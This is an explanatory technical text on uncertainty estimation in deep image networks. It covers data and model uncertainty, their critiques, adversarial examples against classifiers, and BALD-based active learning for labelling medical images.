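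A simpler safeguard is to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, as the NTSB recommended to manufacturers. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with entry and exit ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary intersections, but the software allowed Autopilot there at up to 90 mph. The restriction would have disabled Autopilot on this road without any estimate of uncertainty. NHTSA's later work also concentrated on the driver, and its *Investigation EA22002* examined whether Autopilot undermines drivers' supervision.

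The crash is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate would have saved the driver. The manufacturers already knew that their systems could not handle crossing traffic. Uncertainty estimates are more useful for finding weaknesses that engineers don't yet know about, and for deciding how to fix them.

### A network that predicts its own noise

Kendall and Gal wanted to know whether a network's error came from noise in the photograph or from a lack of training data. They worked on two tasks in which a network makes a prediction for every pixel. In semantic segmentation, it assigns each pixel to a class, such as road, car or footpath. In depth regression, it estimates how far away the object at each pixel is.

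For depth, their network has two outputs per pixel $i$: the predicted distance $\hat{y}_i$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}_i^2$, which represents data uncertainty. The training examples contain only the true distances $y_i$. Nobody has to label how uncertain a pixel is, because the network learns the variance from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{2\hat{\sigma}_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat{\sigma}_i^2\right)$$

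Here $D$ is the number of pixels. The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so the network can reduce the penalty for an error by predicting a large variance. The second term grows with the variance, which discourages the network from predicting a large variance for every pixel.

Suppose the prediction for a pixel is wrong by 2 metres. With a variance of 1, the loss is 2. With a variance of 4, it is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, and with a variance of 16 it rises to 1.51. The lowest loss comes from a variance of 4, the square of the error. The error on a new picture is unknown, but the network can learn to predict a high variance for reflective surfaces, where its errors tend to be large, and a low variance for nearby textured surfaces, where they tend to be small.

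The variance also changes how much the network learns from each pixel. At a variance of 16, a squared error counts one sixteenth as much as at a variance of 1, so mislabelled or very noisy pixels have less influence on training. In practice, the network outputs the logarithm of the variance to avoid dividing by zero. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used absolute errors in the loss instead of squared ones because they found that this usually worked better for images.

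For segmentation, the network predicts a variance for each logit. The method adds random noise of that size to the logits many times and averages the resulting softmax scores. If two classes' logits differ by 2, the higher class scores 88% without noise. If noise shifts the difference to 5 half the time and to −1 the other half, its average score falls to 63%. The repetition takes little extra time because the network itself runs only once.

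The method estimates model uncertainty from the spread of predictions across Monte Carlo dropout passes. For depth, it adds this spread to the predicted noise, as an ensemble does.

### What happened when the data changed

In Kendall and Gal's pictures, data uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and far from the camera. Model uncertainty was high for things that were rare in training, such as people in one set of depth pictures. In one road scene, the network failed to recognise a footpath, and only model uncertainty was high there.

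To test the distinction, they trained networks on a quarter, half or all of a dataset and measured the average uncertainty over all test pixels. The depth networks learned from up to 400 pictures in Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes measured with a laser scanner. The segmentation networks learned from up to 367 road scenes in CamVid. They also tested both kinds of network on unfamiliar pictures from NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

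| Task | Training data | Test data | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
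| Segmentation | Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The two tasks use different units, and the segmentation figures for model uncertainty are in thousandths, so the numbers can be compared only within the same task and column.

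The depth results fit the theory well. With four times as much training data, model uncertainty on familiar scenes fell by 64%, while data uncertainty fell by only 4%. On indoor pictures, only model uncertainty rose.

The segmentation results fit less well with Kendall and Gal's conclusion that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar pictures. Data uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. An engineer who saw only that number could blame the camera, when the problem was that the network had been trained on streets and tested on rooms. Model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, so it was still the better sign of unfamiliar scenes.

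Training the depth network on more outdoor scenes also reduced its model uncertainty on the indoor scenes of NYUv2 from 15.0 to 4.87, even though the training data still included no indoor scenes. That is lower than the 7.73 measured on outdoor scenes for the network trained on a quarter of the data. A threshold for flagging unfamiliar scenes that was set for one network may therefore be useless for the next version.

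The gains in accuracy were small. Researchers score segmentation by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers. On CamVid, the score rose from 67.1% to 67.4% with data uncertainty, 67.2% with model uncertainty and 67.5% with both. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) calls Kendall and Gal's results mainly qualitative and notes that they tested dropout alone. It proposes a broader comparison on street scenes and depth estimation, in which ensembles gave more reliable estimates than dropout.

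### From uncertainty to a remedy

Kendall and Gal gave the same two remedies on a poster about the work that apply to the dog site: more training data for model uncertainty and a more precise sensor for data uncertainty. Suppose a manufacturer finds large depth errors on wet roads and on bicycles with trailers. If data uncertainty is high on the wet roads, more pictures of them will not help much, but a laser scanner might. If model uncertainty is high on the bicycle trailers, the manufacturer should photograph more of them.

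Noise can also come from the labels. If some annotators mark a lowered kerb as road and others mark it as footpath, the network will learn that such pixels are unpredictable. In that case, giving annotators a clearer rule is cheaper than buying a new camera.

An engineer can run the experiment in the table as a check, training on a quarter, half and all of the existing data to see whether errors on the difficult objects are still falling. If they are, more data will probably help, whatever the uncertainty estimate indicates. This takes several training runs, but it measures the effect of more data directly.

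### When the model's own error counts as noise

The diagnosis depends on the predicted variance measuring only noise. *Position*, the critique by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, argues that it also includes systematic error, or bias. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for input $x$, $\hat{f}(x)$ the network's prediction and $\sigma^2(x)$ the true noise. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, which is

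$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{f}(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat{f}(x)\big)^2$$

The second term is the network's error. The loss doesn't separate this error from the noise, so the network outputs the sum of both as data uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. They generated the outcomes from

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \epsilon$$

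where the noise $\epsilon$ has a variance of $x^4$. Between 0 and 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is strong. A good estimate should therefore show high model uncertainty on the left, where the curve is hard to learn, and high data uncertainty on the right.

In one experiment, each member of an ensemble predicted a mean and a variance. Regularisation, a restraint normally applied during training to prevent overfitting, made the networks miss the true curve on the left. The ensemble's estimate of data uncertainty was high there, although the observations contained almost no noise. Its estimate of model uncertainty stayed low because the members all made much the same mistake.

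At $x = 0.1$, the true noise variance is 0.0001. If a network fits a flat line through the middle of the waves, its average squared error is about 0.5, so the variance it learns is roughly 5,000 times too high. An engineer who followed the usual reading and took this variance for measurement noise would buy a better sensor for a region where the measurements are already nearly perfect. The right remedy would be a more flexible network, less regularisation or more examples from that region.

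Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the variation in the predictions. They drew 20 new datasets from the same formula and trained ten networks on each, so the predictions varied with both the data and the randomness in training. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one dataset, captured only the variation due to training and underestimated the total. Training each member on a different resample of the data did not fully correct the underestimate in their experiments. How much an ensemble misses probably depends on the task, since training randomness caused most of the variation in Jain and Bates's experiments.

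Jiménez and colleagues go too far when they argue that if the estimates fail on one input variable, they have little hope of working on images. The curve they chose is hard for their networks to fit, and a large image network might have less bias on its own task. They also report the same problem on a real dataset and with other methods, but those tests were regression tasks too.

Kendall and Gal's depth results give some indirect evidence that, for images, data uncertainty doesn't contain much of the network's own error. When the training set grew from a quarter to the full size, the typical error fell from 5.76 to 3.87, but data uncertainty barely changed. If it had contained much of the network's error, it should have fallen too. The comparison isn't clean, because a network can overfit a small training set and learn a variance that is too low. An average over all pixels could also hide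 a large bias on a few objects, such as thin poles.

Engineers can test for this by measuring the same scene twice or having two people label the same photograph. If the two measurements or labels agree closely where the network predicts a high variance, most of that variance is the network's own error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, on held-out data or with the help of experts, and treating an estimate of model uncertainty as a lower bound.

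### Whether two numbers are better than one

The division into data and model uncertainty leaves out numerical error as well as bias. Training almost never reaches the best possible weights, and nobody knows how far from them it stops. One reviewer raised this objection in the published NeurIPS reviews of Kendall and Gal's paper, and therefore thought the paper had not really answered the question in its title.

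A more practical objection is that the two estimates are often redundant. When Kendall and Gal discarded the most uncertain pixels, accuracy on the rest improved by nearly the same amount with either estimate. They suggested that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, that estimate partly compensates for the missing one. *Position* cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates could be highly correlated, and a 2025 paper in which Kirchhof and colleagues found the common definitions inconsistent with one another. If both estimates are high on the same pixels, engineers can't use them to choose a remedy.

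The strongest recent evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty comes from *Uncertainty quantification for machine learning: One size does not fit all* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), which compared uncertainty measures on several uses. Mutual information, the usual measure of model uncertainty, worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while total uncertainty was more useful for deciding which predictions to withhold. This supports calculating more than one measure, but it doesn't show that either measure identifies the cause of an error.

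In *ValUES*, a study of uncertainty in segmentation that included street scenes, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods could separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. The methods did so on simulated data, where the researchers controlled the ambiguity, but not reliably on real images. High model uncertainty is still a reasonable hint that an object was rare in training, but it doesn't justify an expensive decision about data or sensors without one of the direct checks.

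### Explaining an uncertain prediction

An uncertainty score for a whole image doesn't show what in the image caused it. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), which look for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. An engineer can then compare the original input with the changed one.

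The change has to produce a realistic image, since altering pixels freely could lower the uncertainty with meaningless noise. CLUE therefore uses a second network, a generator $g$, which learns to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into images like those in the training data. For an uncertain image $x_0$, the method searches for the $z$ that minimises, in simplified form,

$$H\big(p(y \mid g(z))\big) + \lambda\, d\big(g(z), x_0\big)$$

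The first term is the model's uncertainty about the generated image, and the second is the distance $d$ from the original, weighted by $\lambda$. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the method might close the gap at the top, which shows that the gap caused the uncertainty.

Antorán and colleagues tested the explanations by asking people to predict whether a model would be uncertain about new examples. Participants shown CLUE's explanations did better than those shown alternatives. The method has two weaknesses for road scenes. First, its generator has to produce convincing images, which is much harder for a street than for a digit. Second, many different changes can lower the uncertainty, so a single explanation may show only one of several causes.

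Other methods mark the responsible region on the original image. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compares five such methods for a score that estimates how far a classifier can be trusted on an image. Some hide or crop parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Another uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images and marks the areas it reconstructs badly. This method and one based on the score's sensitivity to each pixel were the most promising, particularly when something unfamiliar in the image had lowered the score.

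Such a map could show an engineer that a network is uncertain about a trailer but not about the sky behind it. It can only explain uncertainty that the network outputs, so it would not help if the network had confidently labelled the trailer as sky.

### Comparing uncertainty with the plain softmax score

All these tools rely on high uncertainty pointing to errors. The softmax score already indicates errors to some extent, without extra computation. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) tested whether more elaborate scores do better. They noted that separate groups of researchers worked on detecting wrong answers, detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when to withhold a prediction. Each group used its own tests, although all wanted to prevent undetected failures. When they compared the methods on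 the same range of failures, including altered images and new classes, the softmax score was the best overall.

Earlier studies reached other conclusions partly because they often used the AUROC, which does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. Suppose classifier A gets four of ten images wrong and ranks those four as the most uncertain. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 1. Classifier B gets only one image wrong and ranks it fourth, so its AUROC is 0.67. However many of the most uncertain images an operator removes, B leaves no more errors than A, despite its lower AUROC. Removing two images leaves two errors for A and one for B, removing three leaves one error for each, and removing four leaves none for either.

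Jaeger and colleagues therefore used the area under the risk-coverage curve, which reflects both the number of errors and their ranking. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that this measure is flawed too, because it gives too much weight to errors among the few most confident predictions. Their alternative counts undetected errors as a share of all images, including those the system withholds. It changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. Evidently, the scores differ so little that their ranking depends on how researchers measure them.

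These benchmarks concern classifiers that give one answer per image. In segmentation, an engineer looking for the worst images also has to combine thousands of pixel scores into one, and Kahl and colleagues found the choice of method matters a great deal. A CamVid image at the size Kendall and Gal used has 172,800 pixels. If the average uncertainty is 0.05 bits, a distant pedestrian covering 200 pixels with an uncertainty of 1 bit each raises the average only to 0.051 bits. Scoring each image by its highest average over any small patch would rank this image among the most uncertain.

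## Images altered to fool a classifier: uncertainty as a warning

Blur and rare objects cause a classifier to err by accident, but someone can also cause an error deliberately by altering the input, often too slightly for people to notice. Such an input is called adversarial. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the best-known example, a photograph of a panda, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classified it differently.

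### Why the softmax score gives no warning

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect with simple addition. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have an average size of $m$. Shifting every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum increases the logit by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the increase is 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the logit by only about 0.03, so ordinary camera noise rarely has this effect.

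Real networks are not simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation and found that a network's response bends more along the path to an altered image than along a path in a random direction. The sum still shows that many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

The beagle picture on the dog site had logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a score of 94% for "beagle". If an alteration raises the logit for "poodle" from 1 to 8, the site prints "poodle, 98%". The score can't serve as a warning, because the alteration works by raising the wrong class's score. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

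### The argument for model uncertainty

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains why model uncertainty might do better. Natural photographs are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. If an alteration moves the beagle picture outside the region of natural photographs, the plausible functions should disagree about it, as they do about other inputs far from the training data.

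This argument holds only if the altered images lie outside the region where the training data fall and the uncertainty estimate rises there.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an ideal network can't be fooled if it meets two conditions. First, it must treat as equivalent all versions of an image that should have the same label, such as a picture with a beagle on the left and one with the same beagle on the right. Second, its mutual information, which measures disagreement between plausible functions, must exceed a fixed threshold everywhere except in a small neighbourhood around each training image and its equivalents.

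The ideal network either classifies an image correctly or gives a moderate score that shows its uncertainty. Inside a neighbourhood, the output changes too little to alter the answer. Outside, the disagreement keeps the score moderate, because predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information. With two classes and mutual information of at least 0.47 bits, for example, the score must lie between 10% and 90%.

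Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove such a network exists. The second condition is demanding because an altered picture of a beagle is much closer to the original than a picture of a cat is, and the uncertainty has to rise within that short distance.

### Whether altered images lie outside the training data

Nobody knows how probable a given photograph is, so Gal and Smith built a generator of artificial digits for which they could calculate the probability of every image. They then altered these digits step by step to fool an ordinary network. The images' probability fell on average, and it was already low while the altered digits still resembled the originals. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supports this result with a proof that when a network has no training error, such alterations point at right angles to the region where the data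 lie.

Gal and Smith discuss a counterexample. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. After 50 million training points, they could still find points exactly on one of the spheres that the network misclassified. These points lay where data were common, so the first premise was false for them.

Gal and Smith reply that a network designed to ignore rotation would need only one training point per sphere and would make no such errors. The reply works for spheres because rotation is the only change the network has to ignore. They concede that it is very difficult to list the harmless changes for real images.

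*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) notes that altered images can also lie close to the boundary between two classes, or in sparsely covered pockets within a class. So the first premise is often plausible but isn't true of every altered image.

### Smith and Gal's comparison of two warning signals

Predictive entropy can raise false alarms, because it is also high for ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. To compare it with mutual information, Smith and Gal blended 3,000 pairs of digits in two ways. A generator produced plausible intermediate digits, and averaging the pixels produced overlays that don't look handwritten. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the overlays, so it was the better sign that an image lay outside the data.

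They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer, applied dropout only there, and ran each picture 20 times. The task was to separate altered pictures from ordinary ones, some of which contained random noise. They reported these AUROC values for the weaker of two strengths of alteration:

| How the pictures were altered | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
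|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| In many steps | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| In many steps, competition-winning version | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Only mutual information did better than guessing. A value of 0.071 for entropy means that the ordinary picture had the higher entropy in 93% of pairs, so the network was usually more certain about the altered one. Even at its best, mutual information ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

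*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) showed that these values were unreliable. Errors in the published code led the model to accept the noisy pictures and reject both the clean and the altered ones, which made the detection results look too good. After the errors were corrected, the uncertainty separated altered pictures from the rest no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

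Smith and Gal's figures don't clearly support their claim that dropout networks are harder to fool than ordinary ones. The weaker many-step alterations changed the network's answer in 90% of cases with dropout on and 76% with it off.

Smith and Gal themselves pointed out another problem with this reasoning. If an alteration pushes the averaged score for "cat" to 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the mutual information can't exceed the entropy. Both measures are therefore low whenever the classifier is confident enough in a wrong answer.

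### Gaps in the dropout estimate

Smith and Gal also mapped where a dropout network is uncertain. They used a second network to arrange handwritten digits on a two-dimensional map, turned each point of the map back into an image, and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about that image. The uncertainty was reasonable close to the real digits, but farther away the map had "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless shapes, including one it classified as a 2.

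Smith and Gal say the holes occur because all dropout passes vary a single trained network. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights closed some of the holes.

If crude approximation causes the holes, a better approximation should remove them. Gal and Smith tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws complete sets of weights almost exactly in proportion to their plausibility. It showed model uncertainty at some points where dropout showed none.

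It also seemed to resist attack. On the artificial digits, the larger of two alterations changed its answer in 32% of cases, compared with 23% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the alteration changed the answer in 97% of cases and the noise in 3%. Smith and Gal concluded that handling uncertainty properly would make models harder to fool as a side effect.

### Later tests of Bayesian networks

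Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, have not fulfilled that hope. Feng and colleagues tested four kinds, including dropout and the near-exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. When they altered images of real handwritten digits, the accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1%. These alterations were larger than those in Gal and Smith's experiment, but Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks with smaller alterations.

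Feng and colleagues also repeated experiments from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and from the 2022 paper with the right-angle proof. In the published results, near-exact Bayesian networks classified 97% of altered digits correctly, but with corrected code the figure was 2%. They do not dispute the theory in these papers, which concerns the limit of unlimited data and evidently has little bearing on networks of practical size.

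The test of the warning itself used equal numbers of clean and altered digits. Each model refused to classify a growing share of the images, starting with those it was most uncertain about, and its score was its average accuracy on the rest. A useless warning scores about 50% and a perfect one 87.5%.

Dropout reached 83% on images altered in one step, so its uncertainty helped against the weakest kind of alteration. It reached only 25% against a many-step alteration, because its uncertainty tended to be lower for the altered digits than for the clean ones. The near-exact method did better, at 63%, but fell to 48% on pictures of clothes. These alterations were designed only to change the classifier's answer, without regard to the uncertainty estimate. Such warnings have also often failed against attackers who knew about them.

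Random noise did not cause the same problem, and every method averaged more than 97% on a mixture of clean and noisy images. An uncertainty estimate can therefore perform very well on images with accidental disturbances and still be useless on images altered to fool the classifier.

Approximating the posterior more accurately may not help with accidentally corrupted images either. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. It suggests that when cruder Bayesian methods do well on such images, it may be because they approximate the posterior poorly.

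### Why separate networks share the error

Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ensemble gave little protection against altered images, even though its members started from different weights. Their ensemble of twelve networks, trained on handwritten digits, misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of images altered to fool only one member.

Networks of different designs often make the same mistake on an altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a much simpler linear classifier. On altered digits that both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They argue that this happens because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so an alteration that works on one tends to work on the others.

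This weakens the second premise more than the holes do. Someone chose the altered image because it misleads a trained network, and similar networks are likely to be misled in the same way. The argument for model uncertainty depends on the image being an arbitrary point outside the data, where nothing makes the functions agree. The evidence that similar networks are misled together is indirect, because Goodfellow and colleagues measured the errors of networks from 2014, not the disagreement within the ensemble.

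One kind of model that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, the radial basis function (RBF) network, did lose confidence when fooled. Such a network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence was 1.2% on those errors and 60.6% on clean digits. The second premise can therefore hold, though RBF networks generalise poorly to new images, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that kept this resistance to confident errors without high error on the training set.

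Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption that an image outside the data will produce high model uncertainty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, they show that detecting such images and estimating model uncertainty require different scores. A detector should compare how common an image is in each source, whereas mutual information estimates how much error the model could still avoid if it knew the true probabilities. In their comparison of fourteen methods, some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. They did not test altered images, but their result means that a method that estimates avoidable error well may still miss an image outside the data.

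### Defence during training, with uncertainty beside it

Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, has the best record of any defence. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Feng and colleagues write that among methods tested against alterations of the usual strength, only adversarial training has produced results that held up.

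Two Bayesian papers also build in a defence against altered inputs explicitly, rather than relying on good uncertainty estimates to provide one. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) calculates the posterior in a way that accounts for altered inputs, and reports consistently better resistance than with the ordinary posterior. The result covers linear regression, a far simpler model than an image network. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies a similar idea to Bayesian neural networks by including attacks in their training.

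Uncertainty can still help catch the errors that remain after adversarial training. The average confidence in wrong answers on altered digits fell from 97.6% to 81.4% after this training. Goodfellow and colleagues still call that highly confident, but a system that refers every answer below 90% confidence to a person would now catch some of these errors. A hospital or website that already refers uncertain images needs no extra step to get this check, and the reviewer doesn't need to know whether blur, an unfamiliar subject or a crude alteration caused the uncertainty.

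Lust and Condurache caution that low uncertainty doesn't necessarily make an input less likely to lie beyond what the network can judge, so the operator can't assume from a low value that the network can judge the image. Where someone has a motive to alter images, the operator also needs safeguards that don't depend on the network's output, such as controlling who can edit a scan between the machine and the software.

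## Medical images: choosing which ones an expert should label

Hospitals store far more scans than their specialists have time to label. Training a network to recognise melanomas or outline kidneys normally requires images that a specialist has already labelled. Active learning aims to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels by using the network's uncertainty to choose which images the specialist labels next.

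When a network is uncertain about a mammogram, referring it to a radiologist can prevent an error, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. But labeling an image for training is worth the radiologist's time only if the label would change what the network has learned.

### The active learning loop

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, combined active learning with Monte Carlo dropout. They repeated four steps:

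1. Train a network on the few images that already have labels.
2. Run the network on every image in the pool, the collection of unlabelled images, and give each one a score with an acquisition function.
3. Have an expert label the images with the highest scores.
4. Add these images to the training set, train the network again from its original starting point, and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the network is accurate enough or the money for labels runs out. Restarting training each time keeps the network from getting stuck in a poor solution, but it takes longer. Each of Gal and colleagues' experiments on skin lesions took 20 hours.

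### Three acquisition functions

The three main acquisition functions use the softmax scores from $T$ dropout passes. Let $p_t(c)$ be the score of class $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ its average over all passes. Maximum entropy selects the images with the highest predictive entropy, $H(\bar{p})$.

The variation ratio is the probability that the averaged prediction leaves for all classes except the top one:

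$$1 - \max_c \bar{p}(c)$$

BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, selects the images with the highest mutual information, $H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$.

Suppose a network for skin lesions processes three images four times each.

| Image | Probability of "malignant" in the four passes | Predictive entropy | Variation ratio | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred mole | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
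| Unusual mole | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.88 bits | 0.3 | 0.41 bits |
| Ordinary mole | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.02 | 0 |

Maximum entropy and the variation ratio would both send the blurred mole to the specialist. BALD would send the unusual one.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived this rule from the aim of narrowing down the plausible weights $w$ as quickly as possible. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, given the training data $D$ and the still unknown label $y$ of image $x$, is

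$$H[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[w \mid D, x, y]$$

Calculating this directly means updating the weights once for every possible label of every image, or 1,200 times for 600 images with two possible labels each. Houlsby and colleagues used the fact that mutual information is symmetric. A label provides as much information about the weights as the weights provide about the label, and the second quantity can be calculated from the network's outputs alone.

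The two calculations agree for the unusual mole. If the four passes are four equally plausible networks, the uncertainty about which one is right is 2 bits. Suppose the specialist labels the mole benign. The network that gave "malignant" a 10% probability then has a 75% chance of being the right one, the other three have 8.3% each, and the uncertainty falls to 1.21 bits. If the label is "malignant", which has a 70% probability under the average prediction, the uncertainty falls to 1.75 bits. The expected uncertainty after labeling is 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.3 × 1.21 = 1.59 bits. The expected reduction is therefore 0.41 bits, which equals the BALD score.

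For the blurred mole, all four networks gave each answer the same probability. Either label would therefore leave the networks equally plausible, so the specialist's label would not help choose between them.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian processes rather than neural networks. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, maximum entropy did poorly because it does not distinguish noise from a lack of knowledge. On many real datasets, maximum entropy did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. BALD's advantage should therefore be greatest where many images are ambiguous.

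### Handwritten digits and skin lesions

Gal and colleagues first tested the loop on handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images and added 10 per round. The table shows how many labelled images the network needed to reach an error of 10% or 5%, averaged over three repetitions.

| Selection | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
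| Maximum entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

At 5% error, the variation ratio saved 65% of the labels and BALD saved 60%. These savings are large, but they amount to less than a threefold reduction, well short of the "orders of magnitude" that Gal claimed for active learning in his thesis chapter. BALD had no clear advantage over the simpler scores, perhaps because few digits are ambiguous. The mean standard deviation, which averages the spread of each class's score across the passes, saved far fewer labels even though it also measures disagreement.

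The three main acquisition functions led to higher accuracy with dropout on than off. This supports using model uncertainty, but the networks with dropout on also averaged several passes during testing, which may explain part of the gain.

These counts leave out some labels that hospitals would have to pay for. Gal and colleagues used another 100 labelled digits to tune the training, and 5,000 in a later comparison with 1,000 training labels. In that later comparison, the error was 4.66% with random selection, 1.80% with BALD and 1.64% with the variation ratio.

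That comparison included semi-supervised methods, which learn from labelled and unlabelled images together. The best, a ladder network, reached 0.84% error with 1,000 randomly chosen labels and 59,000 unlabelled images. A version more comparable to Gal and colleagues' small network reached 1.53%. Learning from the unlabelled images therefore reduced the error about as much as, or more than, choosing which images to label, and required no extra work from the expert.

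The medical experiment used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. Gal and colleagues set aside 100 benign and 100 malignant images for testing. They started training with 80 benign and 20 malignant images, and the remaining 600 formed the pool. They adapted VGG16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and moved 100 images from the pool to the training set in each round. The images already had expert labels that the researchers could reveal when needed, so no specialist had to label any during the experiment.

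BALD reached a higher AUROC sooner than random selection and selected more malignant images. Only 53 of the 600 images in the pool were malignant, so a random batch of 100 would contain about nine. Some of BALD's advantage may come from supplying more examples of the rare class. The variation ratio, the best method on digits, could not rank the images because it gave them all the same score.

After four rounds, the network trained on the images BALD selected did better than one trained on the whole pool. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD avoided noisy cases, such as similar lesions with different labels, which would have harmed training. They repeated the experiment on two random splits of the data, and the AUROC differed widely between them. The results are encouraging, but they are presented as curves, without stating how many labels BALD saved, so a hospital couldn't use them to plan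 how many images to label.

### When the highest-scoring images are nearly the same

Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to select one image at a time, with a model update after every label. Retraining a deep network that often is slow, and a specialist can't wait for it after each scan. Gal and colleagues therefore took the 10 or 100 images with the highest scores in each round. If the pool contains several photographs of the same lesion, they have similar scores and can fill the batch.

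Suppose four networks, A to D, are equally plausible, and the pool contains these images:

| Image | Probability of "malignant" from A, B, C, D | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit |
| Second photograph of lesion 1 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 bit |
| Lesion 2 | 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% | 0.53 bits |

A specialist with time to label two images would get both photographs of lesion 1. The first label already determines the second, so the pair provides 1 bit of information rather than 2. One photograph of lesion 1 and one of lesion 2 together provide 1.53 bits, because their labels distinguish between different networks.

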